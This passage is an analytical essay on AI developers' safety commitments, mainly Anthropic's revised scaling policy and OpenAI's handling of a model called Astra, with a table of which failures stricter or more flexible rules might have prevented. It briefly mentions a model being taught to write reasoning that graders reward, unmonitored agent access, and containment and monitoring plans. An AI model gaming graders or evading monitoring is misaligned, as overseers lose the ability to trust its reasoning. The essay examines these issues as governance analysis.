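This is a strong argument against committing in advance to safeguards that can't be achieved, but a weaker one against committing to stop. If a company can't protect a model from state-backed attackers, that is a reason to drop the deadline only if we assume the company will build the model. Otherwise, it is a reason not to build it yet. Karnofsky answers that less careful companies would continue anyway, so the case for version 3 depends as much on a judgement about competitors as on anything learned about writing policies.

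### The objection that such rules bind nobody

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The company can also change the new version whenever it likes. Readers of Karnofsky's explanation went further, arguing that if a company can rewrite a rule just before it applies, a pause had always depended on whether the company's leaders wanted one. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

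Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression. But he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, and had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He wanted companies to try out practices that lawmakers could later require of everyone, and had never thought of a voluntary pause as a central aim.

Another defender of the revision conceded that the original approach had depended on becoming law. The defender wrote that this now looked extremely unlikely, so version 3 relied on transparency instead. The forecast has held up poorly, since within ten months the US government was vetting advanced models before release and Congress had three bills to consider. Companies can misjudge politics as easily as capabilities, and Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise shortly before governments became more willing to require such commitments.

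The argument continued in the autumn in an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin listed nine complaints. One was about version 3, and another was that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law, with nothing binding on internal use of its models. Amodei defended both documents as necessary flexibility and pointed to costly steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, such as applying strict biology filters and supporting California's SB 53. He admitted that the company could have handled some of the other matters better.

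The pauses of 2026 support part of this defence. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model even though no threshold required it to, but it also chose how long the delay would last. A good record does little to address Calvin's concern, because a commitment is meant to hold when a company's leaders, finances or opinions change.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would have an incentive to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They also welcome the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models.

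They are concerned, though, that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They say a pause would attract more attention than a report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk but defends a release. If competition is the real obstacle, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also suggest promises the company could have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

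### Which failures each approach would have prevented

The events of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of both positions.

| Failure | Would more detailed early rules have prevented it? | Would more frequent revision have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was still defining safeguards for Critical models after its warning about Astra | Yes | Yes, if a revision had added the detail in time |
| OpenAI had no cybersecurity threshold above the one that Astra reached | Only if the company had planned a further level in 2025 | Yes |
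| Outside testing at OpenAI ended after broad internal use had begun | Yes, with a rule to test first | Not by itself |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a no | Probably, with set rules for handling evidence | No |
| Anthropic had a security target that its staff saw no way to meet | No; an early rule caused the problem | Yes |
| Anthropic's filters had a gap that lasted eleven months | No; the rule already existed | No |

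The last case fits neither side's account. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. The company then had to correct its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had introduced these filters in May 2025, so the gap was probably still open in February 2026, when the company rewrote its policy and published its first Risk Report. A more detailed threshold or another policy revision would not have helped, because someone had to check that the filters were running.

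Several other problems in the August report were failures in daily operations. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists unrestricted agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and training in which Anthropic exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which may teach a model to write reasoning that graders will reward. These failures support the reviewers who want outside audits, however the dispute over commitments is resolved.

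The other rows suggest that the two sides are partly talking about different rules. Karnofsky's examples of harmful rigidity are technical rules that commit a company to a particular standard of security, or to a safeguard chosen before anyone knew how to build it. Companies can't specify these well several years ahead, and a fixed list of tests would have been even worse, because models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure. Early rules would most clearly have prevented procedural failures. A company doesn't need a forecast of AI progress to promise that it will test a model before its staff use it widely, decide how to count survey answers before it sees them, or state when a safety case expires.

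OpenAI's trouble with Astra falls in between. In 2025 the company couldn't have known exactly how to contain a model with Astra's abilities, but it could have written a first design for isolation and monitoring and corrected it every few months. Even an imperfect design would have left less to do in August 2026, and regular corrections would have kept the plan from becoming the kind of unattainable target Karnofsky describes.

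The critics' strongest complaint is about when companies change their rules. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. A company could guard against this by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and looser ones only after, say, six months. Anthropic would then have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or openly break its own policy. It could still have loosened a bad rule, but the change would have taken effect too late for that release.

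A company could repeal the waiting period too, unless a law or an outside body prevented it. California's law doesn't prevent this, because it lets developers apply a change immediately and publish it afterwards.
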